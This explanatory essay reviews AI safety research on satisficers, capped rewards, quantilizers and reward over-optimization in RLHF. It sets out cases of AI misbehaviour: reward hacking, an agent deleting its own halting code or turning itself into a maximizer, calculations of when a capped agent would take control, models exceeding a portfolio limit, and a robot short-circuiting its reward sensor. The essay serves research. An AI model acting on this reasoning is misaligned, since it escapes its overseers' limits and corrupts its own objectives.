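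Quality depended on where the thresholds were set. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10 percent, quality rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. When they raised the thresholds by 10 percent, training pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful, and quality was again lower.

Finding good thresholds took ten training runs and repeated measurements of true quality. A search method that adjusted the thresholds during a single run used much less computation but still needed those measurements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model and similarly finds the threshold by comparing the proxy with a stand-in for true quality.

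### Fixed caps and moving caps

Capping the reward is simpler. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, another small language model, and had a larger model judge whether its answers had improved. When the reward was the raw proxy score, the score kept rising while the answers became almost useless. Counting every score above 5 as 5 substantially reduced the problem.

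A cap that moved with the model's own performance didn't help. This method limits the reward to within one standard deviation of the running average score, so the cap rises as the model's scores rise.

The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers on a standard benchmark, after an adjustment for length.

| Reward used in training | Answers preferred to the original model's |
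|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 percent |
| Score limited to a range around the running average | 0 percent |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0 percent |
| PAR, a reward that levels off gradually | 70.8 percent |

PAR, Fu and colleagues' own method, compares an answer's score with that of a reference answer and applies an S-shaped function to the difference. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Going from 3 points above the reference to 5 adds only 0.04, so training does little to push the model toward extreme scores.

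The rescaled score also did well, although it never levels off in this way. Part of the benefit of bounded rewards may therefore come from avoiding the unstable training that large rewards cause, not from stopping at a target. Consistent with this, PAR made less difference with a training method that lacks the component most sensitive to large rewards.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the reward between 0 and a limit B that is best for the user when there is also a penalty for moving away from the original model. This reward is B for every answer above a quality threshold and 0 for every answer below it, much like the two-valued pay-off of Simon's house seller. The threshold should equal the average quality the model achieves with this reward.

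Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and scales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1 and the user's values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer 23 percent of the time. With rewards of 0 and 3, that rises to 69 percent. The average quality is then 1.69, which lies between the values of the two answers, as a threshold should.

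The limit B also restrains the model because, when no reward is negative, no answer can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was originally, or about 20 times in this example. Wang and colleagues found that models exploited flaws in the reward model less when the reward was capped, but they stress that a cap alone doesn't produce the best results for users.

### How far a proxy can be trusted

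The right stopping point also depends on how much data the proxy is based on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N answers is then on average at most σ√(2 log N) better than a typical one. A dataset of M pairwise comparisons includes at most 2M answers, so even an agent that uses the data perfectly can't gain much more than σ√(2 log 2M).

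The KL divergence K similarly limits the possible gain to σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow roughly in proportion to log M, because a smaller K leaves potential gains unused and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Raising M from 1,000 to a million increases log M from about 6.9 to about 13.8, so a thousand times as much data only doubles the divergence that the proxy can support and raises the possible gain by about 41 percent.

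They tested the formula on reward models trained with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. But like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people, so their tests don't cover errors in people's judgments.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, much more capable agents pursuing a fixed, flawed objective tend to cause catastrophe, even though random behavior would be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents this and produces valuable outcomes. The outcome depends heavily on choosing the right limit, as it does on choosing the right target.

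### Shopping with the wrong values

The SatisfIA project built two toy models to find out when a maximizer with an inaccurate proxy does damage. In one, an agent divides a household's budget among several goods. A good with value c that receives a share f of the budget contributes c × log f to the household's utility, so the best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its value.

Suppose two goods have a value of 1 each, so each should get half the budget. An agent that underestimates one of them tenfold gives it 1/11 of the budget, and the household loses about 1.1 units of utility. The loss is about 3.2 units if the agent underestimates the good a hundredfold, and infinite if it leaves the good out entirely.

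*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such omissions more generally. In its model, different features of the world compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. If the optimization converges, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could still take resources from an omitted feature and use them to increase one that the proxy counts. An agent with a modest target doesn't need to go this far, but the target doesn't prevent it from doing so.

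The SatisfIA project also generated 1,000 random budgets and ranked them by the agent's estimates of their value. When these estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3, the top-ranked budget was still the best choice on average. When they were wrong by a factor of about 20, true value rose with the ranking until about the top 50 budgets, then fell sharply. In that case, an agent that always picked the budget at the 95th percentile would have done better than a maximizer.

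The project's members expect that an agent could maximize instead of stopping at a target, and still avoid such a fall, if it knew how unreliable its estimates were and allowed for this. If it misjudged their reliability, the problem might return.

In the other model, an agent learns a person's preferences from a slightly unreliable ranking of 20 examples, then rates 1,000 new options. Maximizing, or choosing the top-rated option, made both very bad and very good results more likely than choosing at random. The top-rated option was actually among the worst 200 in about a quarter of the simulations, compared with a fifth for a random choice, and among the best 100 in about another quarter, compared with a tenth.

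### Quantilizers

A quantilizer also does not simply pick the highest-ranked action, but it comes with a guarantee. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The designer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction.

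The expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of using the trusted distribution. To see why, let P(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its cost, which the agent's utility function may ignore entirely. The cost can't be negative. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and reduces that of all other actions to 0. (An action on the boundary ends up in between.) No action therefore has a probability above P(a)/q, and the expected cost is at most

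Σ (P(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a).

The last sum is the expected cost under the trusted distribution.

For example, suppose a human trader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a plan that crashes the market, at a cost of $1 billion. The trader's expected cost is $10,000. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of the trader's plans has an expected cost of at most $1 million, even if crashing the market is the most profitable plan, in which case a maximizer would choose it every time.

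Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, an agent does best by acting as a quantilizer does, giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows until none is left to assign.

Suppose human gardeners are equally likely to pump any amount between 0 and 12 liters. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth pumps between 10.8 and 12 liters, for an average benefit of about 98. It never floods the garden because no gardener pumps enough to flood it.

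### Why a target alone gives no such bound

If a trading agent can pick any plan that meets its target, and crashing the market is one of those plans, it may pick the crash every time. Its expected cost is then $1 billion, 100,000 times the human trader's. If the human trader had only a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing the crash, the factor would be 10 million, so there is no general limit on the factor.

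But suppose the agent repeatedly draws plans from the trusted distribution and carries out the first one that meets its target. The agent is then a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the distribution that meets the target. Its expected damage is at most twice the trader's if half of the trader's plans meet the target, but the bound rises to a million times the trader's if only one in a million does. A modest target therefore limits the damage, but only because the agent chooses at random from plans that people would plausibly use.

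Wang and colleagues' threshold reward has a similar effect. If the threshold stays fixed while B increases, the model's answers increasingly resemble random draws from its original answers that exceed the threshold.

The quantilizer's guarantee limits expected harm only relative to the trusted distribution. If people already take dangerous risks, multiplying the expected harm by 10 or 100 may be unacceptable. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If an agent takes ten actions and picks each from the top tenth, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying the rule once to the whole plan avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

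### Setting the number

A safe threshold for a proxy depends on more than the proxy itself. Gao and colleagues found that true quality peaked at a higher value with reinforcement learning than when they picked the best of n answers, even when they compared the two methods by proxy score. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best thresholds for two scores used together differed from the best threshold for each score alone. So a designer who changes the training method or adds another measure may have to find the threshold again.

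Whoever sets the target needs some information about true value. Moskovitz and colleagues measured true value directly, and Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires a known limit on the proxy's error. The moving cap in Fu and colleagues' experiments used only the proxy's scores and gave no protection.

Even a perfectly placed target limits only what the agent measures. A robot that pumps exactly 10 liters can take them from a neighbor's well, and the garden will look just as healthy. Designers could add the well's water level as another measure with its own acceptable range, as in Dima and colleagues' method, but they would have to anticipate the problem. A quantilizer's bound applies even to side effects that nobody has listed, provided the people whose behavior it starts from rarely cause them.

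## Does having enough remove the reasons to gather more resources?

A robot whose goal is to pump ten liters of water gains nothing by pumping an eleventh. It may still benefit from a second flow meter, spare batteries and a fence around the well, in case it has miscounted or somebody interferes. An agent with a modest target could therefore gather resources much as a maximizer does, and writers on AI safety have given several arguments that it would.

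### Never quite certain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be completely certain of the count, since its sensors or memory may be faulty. Counting again would make it slightly more certain, as would better instruments and more computers to analyze the readings, so it keeps counting and acquiring resources. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes a version of Bostrom's story with 32 paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12* summarizes a book chapter of his that uses ten.

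Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million clips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that the number is right. Let ε be the probability that the number is wrong, and suppose a check finds an existing error with probability d, and the agent then corrects it. If the agent halts, its expected utility is 1 − ε. If it checks once more before halting, its expected utility is 1 − ε(1 − d). The check therefore adds εd, which is positive as long as the agent has any doubt and the check has any chance of finding an error.

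The figures in the table are for an initial doubt of 1 percent and checks that find 90 percent of errors. Each figure is an average over the possible results of each check.

| Checks so far | Probability that the number is wrong | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |

An agent with a target number of clips always prefers to check its count again, because stopping gains it nothing and each check cuts its doubt to a tenth but never removes it. A maximizer with linear utility would soon go back to making clips, because one more clip is worth more to it than a slightly surer count. The agent with a target has nothing else to do, so it checks again even if that raises its chance of having met the target by only one part in a trillion.

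If the goal is to make at least a set number of clips, the agent can also become more certain of success by making spares. Suppose it needs ten good clips, and each clip has a 1 percent chance of being defective. It succeeds 90.4 percent of the time if it makes ten clips, 99.5 percent if it makes eleven and 99.98 percent if it makes twelve. The agent therefore has a reason to make spares, even though good clips beyond the tenth add nothing to the capped total.

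Bostrom's argument doesn't require the agent to wish to dominate, only to want the right number of paperclips. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that an intelligent machine needn't have any wish to dominate, since being smart is different from wanting something. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom's argument.

### A price on checking

Bostrom does attach a condition. In the passage about 32 paperclips, the agent keeps testing as long as this has no relevant cost and no other action has a higher expected utility. So suppose each check lowers the agent's utility by c. Another check is worthwhile only if

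εd > c,

and the agent halts as soon as ε ≤ c/d. It doesn't need to look further ahead. Its doubt falls as it checks, so if the next check isn't worthwhile, later ones won't be either.

If c is one millionth, the agent in the table halts after four checks. If c is one trillionth, it halts after ten. The number of checks is

log(εd/c) / log(1/(1 − d)),

rounded up, where ε is the doubt at the start. Making the checks a million times cheaper therefore adds only six of them. So a very small cost is enough to end the recounting, provided that it's part of what the agent cares about and reflects the harm the checks do. If the agent only pays for its time, a check that takes one second and uses a whole city's electricity is cheap.

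The calculation also assumes that every check is as informative as the last, but a camera that mistakes staples for paperclips will make the same mistake on every count. Once the agent has learned what it can from the camera, d is close to zero and counting again with it isn't worthwhile, though counting with a different instrument might be. One commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* expects that the main uncertainty would soon be whether these objects are what the user meant by paperclips, and that a sensible machine would ask. Another replies that the machine could ask and still find something else to check.

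Other readers suggested different ways to make the agent stop. One is to give it the goal of making the clips and then halting as quickly as possible, so that it stops once halting sooner counts for more than reducing its remaining doubt. This is another way to penalize checking. Another suggestion is to let the agent become as confident as it can with a fixed amount of resources. A deadline also helps. If the clips are due at noon, nothing the agent learns after noon can matter, though it could still use everything within reach before then.

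The puzzle in the post's title is about a simpler rule, which is to halt once the probability of success exceeds some level p, such as 99 percent. According to the post, the agent can follow this rule without being certain that it is 99 percent certain, which it can never be and which might seem to start the problem over again. The program halts when its probability exceeds p, whether or not it also assesses that probability, just as a thermostat turns off the heating without checking its own reading.

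The rule should work in a program that can't change its own code and doesn't know the rule is there. But a commenter pointed out that if the agent can rewrite itself and still wants success to be as probable as possible, it has a reason to delete the line that makes it halt. To remove that reason, the stopping rule would have to be part of what the agent wants, as it is for a satisficer. Whether a satisficer would leave its own code unchanged is a separate problem.

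### Sally rewrites herself

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that having enough might not remove an agent's reasons to gather more resources. Suppose an agent is content with any plan whose expected total reaches its target. A maximizer's expected total is at least as high as a satisficer's, because the satisficer will sometimes choose a worse plan. If the plans that reach the target are complicated and the agent can easily edit its own code, the simplest way to succeed may be to turn itself into a maximizer and leave the planning to its new self. Armstrong concludes that, without very carefully written rules against this, satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

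Sally, a game-show contestant who wants an average of 9 paperclips, is a satisficer who has to change. Before a coin toss, she considers what each version of herself would do.

| Sally's rule | If she loses the toss | If she wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any offer of at least 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Get as many as possible | 8 | 10 | 9 |

As a satisficer she expects to miss her target, and as a maximizer she expects to meet it, so she becomes a maximizer.

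Sally has this problem because she makes one decision at a time. If she chose a whole strategy before the toss and stuck to it, she would plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximizer, but that's true here only because 9 is the highest average Sally can get. With a target of 8.8, she could plan to refuse the 9 only 60 percent of the time, for an average of 9.6 when she wins and 8.8 overall. Another commenter noted more generally that when several strategies meet the target, such an agent can still choose among them by whatever rule it had before.

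Several readers objected that an agent already above its target has no reason to change. If Sally's target were 8, her old rule would be good enough. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would meet the target by itself, while remaining a satisficer might not. This seems right for an agent that hasn't found a plan yet. For an agent that already has a good plan, it shows only that becoming a maximizer is allowed, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the post's title.

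The agent's behavior then depends on how it breaks ties. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* describes an agent that picks at random among all actions likely enough to achieve its goal, perhaps with a preference for doing nothing. With that preference, an agent above its target would leave its code alone. But if no action is likely enough to succeed, the agent takes the one with the best chance, and the commenter notes that this gives it a reason to turn itself into an optimizer. The agent is therefore safer after it has succeeded than when it has fallen behind, much like the gambler who plays boldly.

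Even an agent that can't edit its own code could build a maximizer to work for it. An agent that needs a million paperclips might build a machine that makes as many as it can, because "as many as you can" is a simple instruction. The machine would keep going after the millionth clip, even though the agent is satisfied. An agent that satisfices on the expected total, or has a capped utility, gains nothing by switching the machine off. One commenter adds that the helper needn't be a maximizer, since a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself would be dangerous enough.

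This seems to me the more serious problem, because—

unlike rewriting one's own code—handing work to a machine requires no special access. An exact-target agent would at least have a reason to switch the machine off, since extra clips would push its total past the target.

Another reader doubted that an agent with several targets could safely maximize any one of them, since that might use up what the others need. Armstrong replied that several targets reduce to one. With quantities U₁ and U₂ and targets N₁ and N₂, the agent can satisfice the worse of the two margins, min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), with a target of 0. This combined target is stricter than the two separate ones. For example, a coin toss that yields 2 of one quantity and none of the other averages 1 of each, which meets two targets of 0.9, but the worse margin is always −0.9. The reader replied that an agent with targets for hundreds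 of things people value would find it hard to neglect the rest, even if it maximized the worst margin.

### An upper limit

A satisficer may become a maximizer because if one plan meets its threshold, so does any plan with a higher expected total, including the maximizer's. With an upper limit, a higher total is no longer always acceptable. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes agents that want their expected utility to lie within a range, and so reject plans that would put it above that range. These agents closely resemble the exact-target agent.

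In Armstrong's example, three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action, selected at random, will become unavailable, and the agent must choose between the other two. Suppose it has to decide in advance how it would choose from each pair.

| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
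| Take the least | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Take 5 if possible, otherwise 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Take 5 if possible, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| First circle | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Second circle | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Two more policies average 3.33 and 6.67. Unless the agent chooses at random, only the two circular policies meet the aspiration. In the first, the agent chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No utility function can rank three options in a circle, so an agent following this policy isn't maximizing any utility over the three outcomes.

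This agent doesn't need to commit in advance. It can wait for the draw, take the 5 if it's available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But if the actions yield 0, 4 and 11 instead, it may be left with 0 and 4 and be unable to get above 4. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the draw to follow one of the circles, which still average 5. Becoming a maximizer would be a mistake, because it would then average 8.67 instead of 5.

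So self-modification doesn't always lead to maximizing, but it may not preserve the original design either. In a comment, Armstrong calls such agents highly unstable and expects them usually to turn into something else very quickly.

The upper limit also does less for safety than it appears to. A reader worried that the agent would gather unlimited resources to become 99.999 percent sure, rather than 99.9 percent sure, of staying in the target range. Armstrong replied that the agent doesn't have to do this, because the range applies to expected utility. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a plan with a 90 percent chance of utility 1 and a 10 percent chance of utility 0 already qualifies, with an expected utility of 0.9. Allowing for faulty sensors might only lower the 90 percent to 89. But the agent could still follow an extreme plan and add enough deliberate waste to bring its expected utility back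 down into the range.

For example, an agent that wants between nine and eleven paperclips could build factories across a continent, make a trillion clips and melt down all but ten, because its range limits only how many clips remain. A reader suggested that designers could limit the variance as well as the average. That would rule out a gamble between a trillion clips and none, but it would still allow this plan, which leaves exactly ten clips every time.

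### Two fruits and a ghost

The arguments so far concern an agent's reasons for wanting more. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, instead count the goals an agent could have. Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple.

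Their satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, among all options whose expected utility is at least t. Its chance of choosing something from a set X is therefore

(options in X that reach t) / (all available options that reach t).

Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the ghost, the cherry and the apple in six ways. The table shows how many of these assignments make the agent more likely to choose a fruit, and how many make it more likely to choose the ghost.

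| Threshold t | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Ghost more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 is good enough, so the satisficer acts like a maximizer. At 3, two outcomes are good enough. If the ghost is worth 0, both are fruits. Otherwise one is the ghost and the other is a fruit, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. (Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that two-thirds of the assignments favor the fruits at this threshold, but in their figures two of the six do, and the other four are ties.) At 0, all three outcomes are good enough, and two of them are fruits.

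The chance of choosing a fruit, averaged over the six assignments, is two-thirds at every threshold. Each outcome takes every position in the ranking equally often, so no rule that depends only on the numbers can favor one outcome overall. Lowering the target therefore doesn't weaken the tendency to stay alive.

The general theorem applies when a larger set of options contains n copies of a smaller one. A copy is the same set with its outcomes relabeled in a way that leaves the full list of available options unchanged. Among all reorderings of a utility function, at least n times as many make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. For example, if an assignment of utilities makes the agent favor the ghost over the fruits, swapping the ghost's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent favor the fruits instead. Each assignment that favors the ghost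 therefore corresponds to two that favor the fruits.

This argument applies even if the agent doesn't maximize utility. It requires only that changing the utilities can redirect the agent's choice, which Turner and Tadepalli call being "retargetable". They prove that every rule based solely on the expected utilities of the available options has this tendency, including one that picks the worst option.

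Suppose an agent picks the option whose expected utility is closest to 5. Of the six assignments, four give the 5 to a fruit and two give it to the ghost. An agent that aims for an exact target and considers nothing else about its plans therefore chooses a fruit under as many assignments as a maximizer does.

However, Turner and Tadepalli's result may not apply to agents that consider more than expected utility. They prove it for quantilizers only if the starting distribution gives every option the same probability. A quantilizer that starts from human behavior favors what people usually do, whatever utilities it is given. SatisfIA's safety criteria, such as a preference for plans that keep the future predictable, also depend on more than expected utility.

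The theorem is about agents that choose among outcomes and can bring them about. In Pac-Man, a player who picks a random ending and steers toward it will usually have to survive for a while, whereas one who presses buttons at random soon dies. Ability matters because new rewards can redirect an agent only toward outcomes it can reach. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can get a key in the first room but has to explore further for a sword. If an agent has learned to reach both, making the sword worth more than the key will make it leave the room. An older learning program that never finds the exit stays there whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally produce agents that are easier to redirect, and therefore more inclined to seek power.

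### What the count leaves out

Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind show considerably less than readers have assumed. The paper examines an earlier theorem about maximizers, by Turner and other colleagues, but many of its objections also apply to Turner and Tadepalli's results.

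One objection is that the count depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. In the Pac-Man example, if going left led to a choice of ten dreams instead of the ghost, only two of the twelve outcomes would be fruits, so the average chance of choosing a fruit would drop from two-thirds to one-sixth.

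If agents would behave this way, designers have an easy way to stop them from resisting shutdown. But a clever agent might not, because it would see that all the dreams are much alike, and in that case counting outcomes isn't a good guide to what agents do.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do from what it would do if its values were swapped. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were reversed. But this person was never likely to end up with the reversed values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make that more likely. The theorem counts assignments of utility, so inferring a probability from it requires a further assumption about how agents acquire their goals, and a company that wants paperclips doesn't choose its AI's goals at random.

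How often and how badly training goes wrong is thus an empirical question, and Thorstad is fairly optimistic about it. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to give people tumors to speed up its research. This shows the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about how an agent acts while pursuing a target. In tests by Ling and colleagues, some models refused every explicit request to exceed a portfolio limit but usually exceeded it when they had only a return goal.

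Thorstad also questions how much power an agent would seek. Nearly everyone finds money useful, but few people rob banks, because they care about other things too. Similarly, a theorem about which of two options an agent tends to prefer doesn't show that it would disempower humanity to get that option. The objection is especially relevant to an agent with a target, which may need only a little power to reach it.

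Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option leaves open every distribution that a second option does, and more, an expected-utility maximizer with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first option. The maximizer is practically certain to choose it if, for every distribution available under the second option, the first option also lets the agent make any outcome slightly more probable.

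These results apply to a capped-utility agent, which is a kind of maximizer. If it has a 99 percent chance of reaching its target, and more power would raise this to 99.9 percent, it prefers to gain the power. This generalizes the recounting argument. The results don't apply to a satisficer with a threshold of 95 percent, because both options are acceptable to it.

Tarsney adds that a maximizer will accept some risk to gain power of the second kind. The same figures show how much. If the attempt fails completely with probability r, the capped-utility agent makes it only if

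(1 − r) × 0.999 > 0.99,

which means that r must be below about 0.9 percent. If its chance of success is already 99.9999 percent, r must be below one in a million, because the agent can't gain more than its remaining doubt. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because people would resist and might win. For a capped-utility agent that is nearly sure of its target, even a tiny chance of defeat is a sufficient reason to leave things as they are. A paperclip maximizer, which could gain vastly more clips, would accept far worse odds.

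Most real choices also involve giving something up, and then it's often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives an agent prize A with probability 1/2, prize B with probability 1/3 and prize C with probability 1/6. Going down lets it choose between a lottery with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the same prizes and one with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more choice, but the agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore can't predict which it will do.

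An agent's choice is easier to predict when one of its options would give it close to absolute power. Taking that option rules out almost no outcomes, so nearly every goal favors it. Even a capped-utility agent whose goal is to make a million paperclips would have enough reason to take control if the attempt were less likely to fail than the agent currently is to miss its target.

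## What happens when the tally is wrong?

An agent designed to stop at its target stops when its tally reaches the target, and the tally can be wrong through no fault of the agent's, such as when a sensor slips or a program loses a record. The garden robot from an earlier section should pump 10 liters a day and uses a flow meter to measure how much it has pumped. The table shows how much it pumps when the meter is faulty, and the benefit to the garden, which is again 20x − x² for x liters.

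| Fault | Reading after x liters | Liters pumped | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | 10 | 100 |
| Reads 3 too low | x − 3 | 13 | 91 |
| Reads 3 too high | x + 3 | 7 | 91 |
| Counts half of each liter | x/2 | 20 | 0 |
| Stuck at zero | 0 | never stops | −300 at the pump's limit of 30 liters |

If the meter reads ax + b after x liters, a robot with a target of T stops at

x = (T − b)/a.

If the meter reads 3 liters too low, the robot pumps 3 extra liters, whether its target is 10 liters or 1,000. If the meter counts only half of each liter, the robot pumps twice its target, so with a target of 1,000 liters it pumps 2,000. As the fraction counted approaches 0, the amount pumped grows without limit.

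In this garden, small errors in either direction are equally harmless, but that isn't true of every task. A small bird that needs 100 units of food by nightfall will starve if it overcounts by 3 and stops at 97, but 3 extra units would do it no harm.

Most of these faults wouldn't affect a maximizer with linear utility. A constant error adds the same amount to every plan's expected total, and counting half of each gain halves every expected total, so the best plan stays the best. Only errors that differ between plans mislead it, such as a camera that counts clips from one machine twice. Both those errors and constant ones can mislead an agent that acts on its progress.

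However, the maximizer floods the garden even when its meter works. A robot with a target does that much damage only if its meter is stuck at or near zero.

A wrong tally can also lead to bad choices before the agent reaches its target. Suppose the capped-utility agent has a cap of 10 and chooses between a sure gain of 2 units and a 50% chance of gaining 6. If it has 8 units but its tally reads 5, it gambles, for an expected utility of 9, when it could have had 10 for certain. If it has 5 but its tally reads 8, it takes the sure 2 and ends with 7, although the gamble had an expected utility of 7.5.

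### Misread gains and mistaken models

The two ways of carrying a target forward, the hard update and rescaling, are vulnerable to different errors. Suppose a robot should pick 14 apples and gets 6 from the first tree. Under the hard update, its new target should be 8. If its counter registers only 4, the target becomes 10 instead. Every later target is also 2 too high, even if the counter never makes another mistake, so the robot ends up with 16 apples.

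Under rescaling, the robot doesn't use the number of apples it has received, so the faulty counter has no effect. But if its model predicts 6 apples from a tree that yields 4, the robot sets its new target to 8 and ends up with 12. The hard update would have corrected this error by subtracting the 4 apples the robot actually received.

Dumas also tested mixtures of the two rules. The table includes an equal mixture, which subtracts the average of the counted gain and the predicted gain. The table assumes that the robot makes no further errors.

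| Rule | Counter registers 4 of 6 apples | Model predicts 6 apples, tree yields 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard update | 16 | 14 |
| Rescaling | 14 | 12 |
| Equal mixture | 15 | 13 |

Errors in the counter and the model both carry over to the mixture, each at half its size. If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 apples, the mixture's error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 apples.

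Errors in a running tally also accumulate. A counter that misses one apple at each of five trees makes the robot pick five too many. Random errors partly cancel out, but the sum of 100 independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, still has a standard deviation of 10. Discounting makes old errors larger, since the agent divides its remaining target by γ at every step. If γ is 0.9, an error of 2 apples grows to 5.7 after ten updates.

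Rescaling depends on both the agent's model and its ability to observe the state of the world correctly. In Dumas's example, the rescaling agent first receives either 15 or 1, and it averages 10 because it sometimes takes another 9 after receiving the 1. If it always mistakes the state after the 1 for the state after the 15, it never takes the 9, and its average falls to 8.

An agent can avoid carrying old errors forward if it can count what it has from scratch, as the household does with its apples before each shopping trip. Even if the household undercounts by 3 every week, it keeps 8 apples in reserve instead of 5, and the surplus stays at 3.

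For some tasks, a physical limit is more reliable than any count. A garden robot with a 10-liter tank and no way to refill it can't pump more than 10 liters, even if its meter is stuck at zero.

### An agent that doubts its tally

An agent that knows its tally may be wrong can average over the possible true totals. Suppose the tally is equally likely to be 3 too low, correct or 3 too high, and the agent has a capped utility with a cap of 10. Each further unit costs it c in effort. The unit raises its utility by 1 if the true total is still below 10, and otherwise adds nothing, so the agent continues as long as

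P(true total < 10) > c.

When the tally reads 7, the true total may be 4, 7 or 10, so this probability is two-thirds. It falls to one-third when the tally reads 10 and to zero when the tally reads 13.

| Cost of each unit | Tally when the agent stops | Possible true totals |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | 13 | 10, 13 or 16 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 10 | 7, 10 or 13 |
| Between 2/3 and 1 | 7 | 4, 7 or 10 |

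An agent that trusted its tally would stop at a reading of 10 in all three cases. Doubt makes a capped-utility agent collect more when collecting takes little effort and less when it takes a lot. An exact-target agent still stops at 10, because the possible errors average to zero.

Doubt can also save an agent whose tally is stuck at zero. Suppose each attempt at the task yields one unit half the time, and the agent initially believes there is a 1 percent chance that its counter is broken and will never move. After n attempts with nothing counted, the probability that the counter is broken is

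0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 2⁻ⁿ).

This comes to 56 percent after 7 attempts and 91 percent after 10. After 20 attempts, the agent is almost certain that the counter is broken and estimates that it has about 10 units, one for every two attempts. An exact-target agent with a target of 10 would therefore stop around then. If it had assigned zero probability to a broken counter, it would have continued forever.

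The agent detects a faulty counter by comparing its count with a prediction of how often it should succeed. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may treat a working counter as faulty.

### The robot in the shower

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies false readings in general. In its model, every state s of the world has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only C(s, r(s)), where C is a "corruption function" that can change the reward differently in each state. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there, whatever the true reward is.

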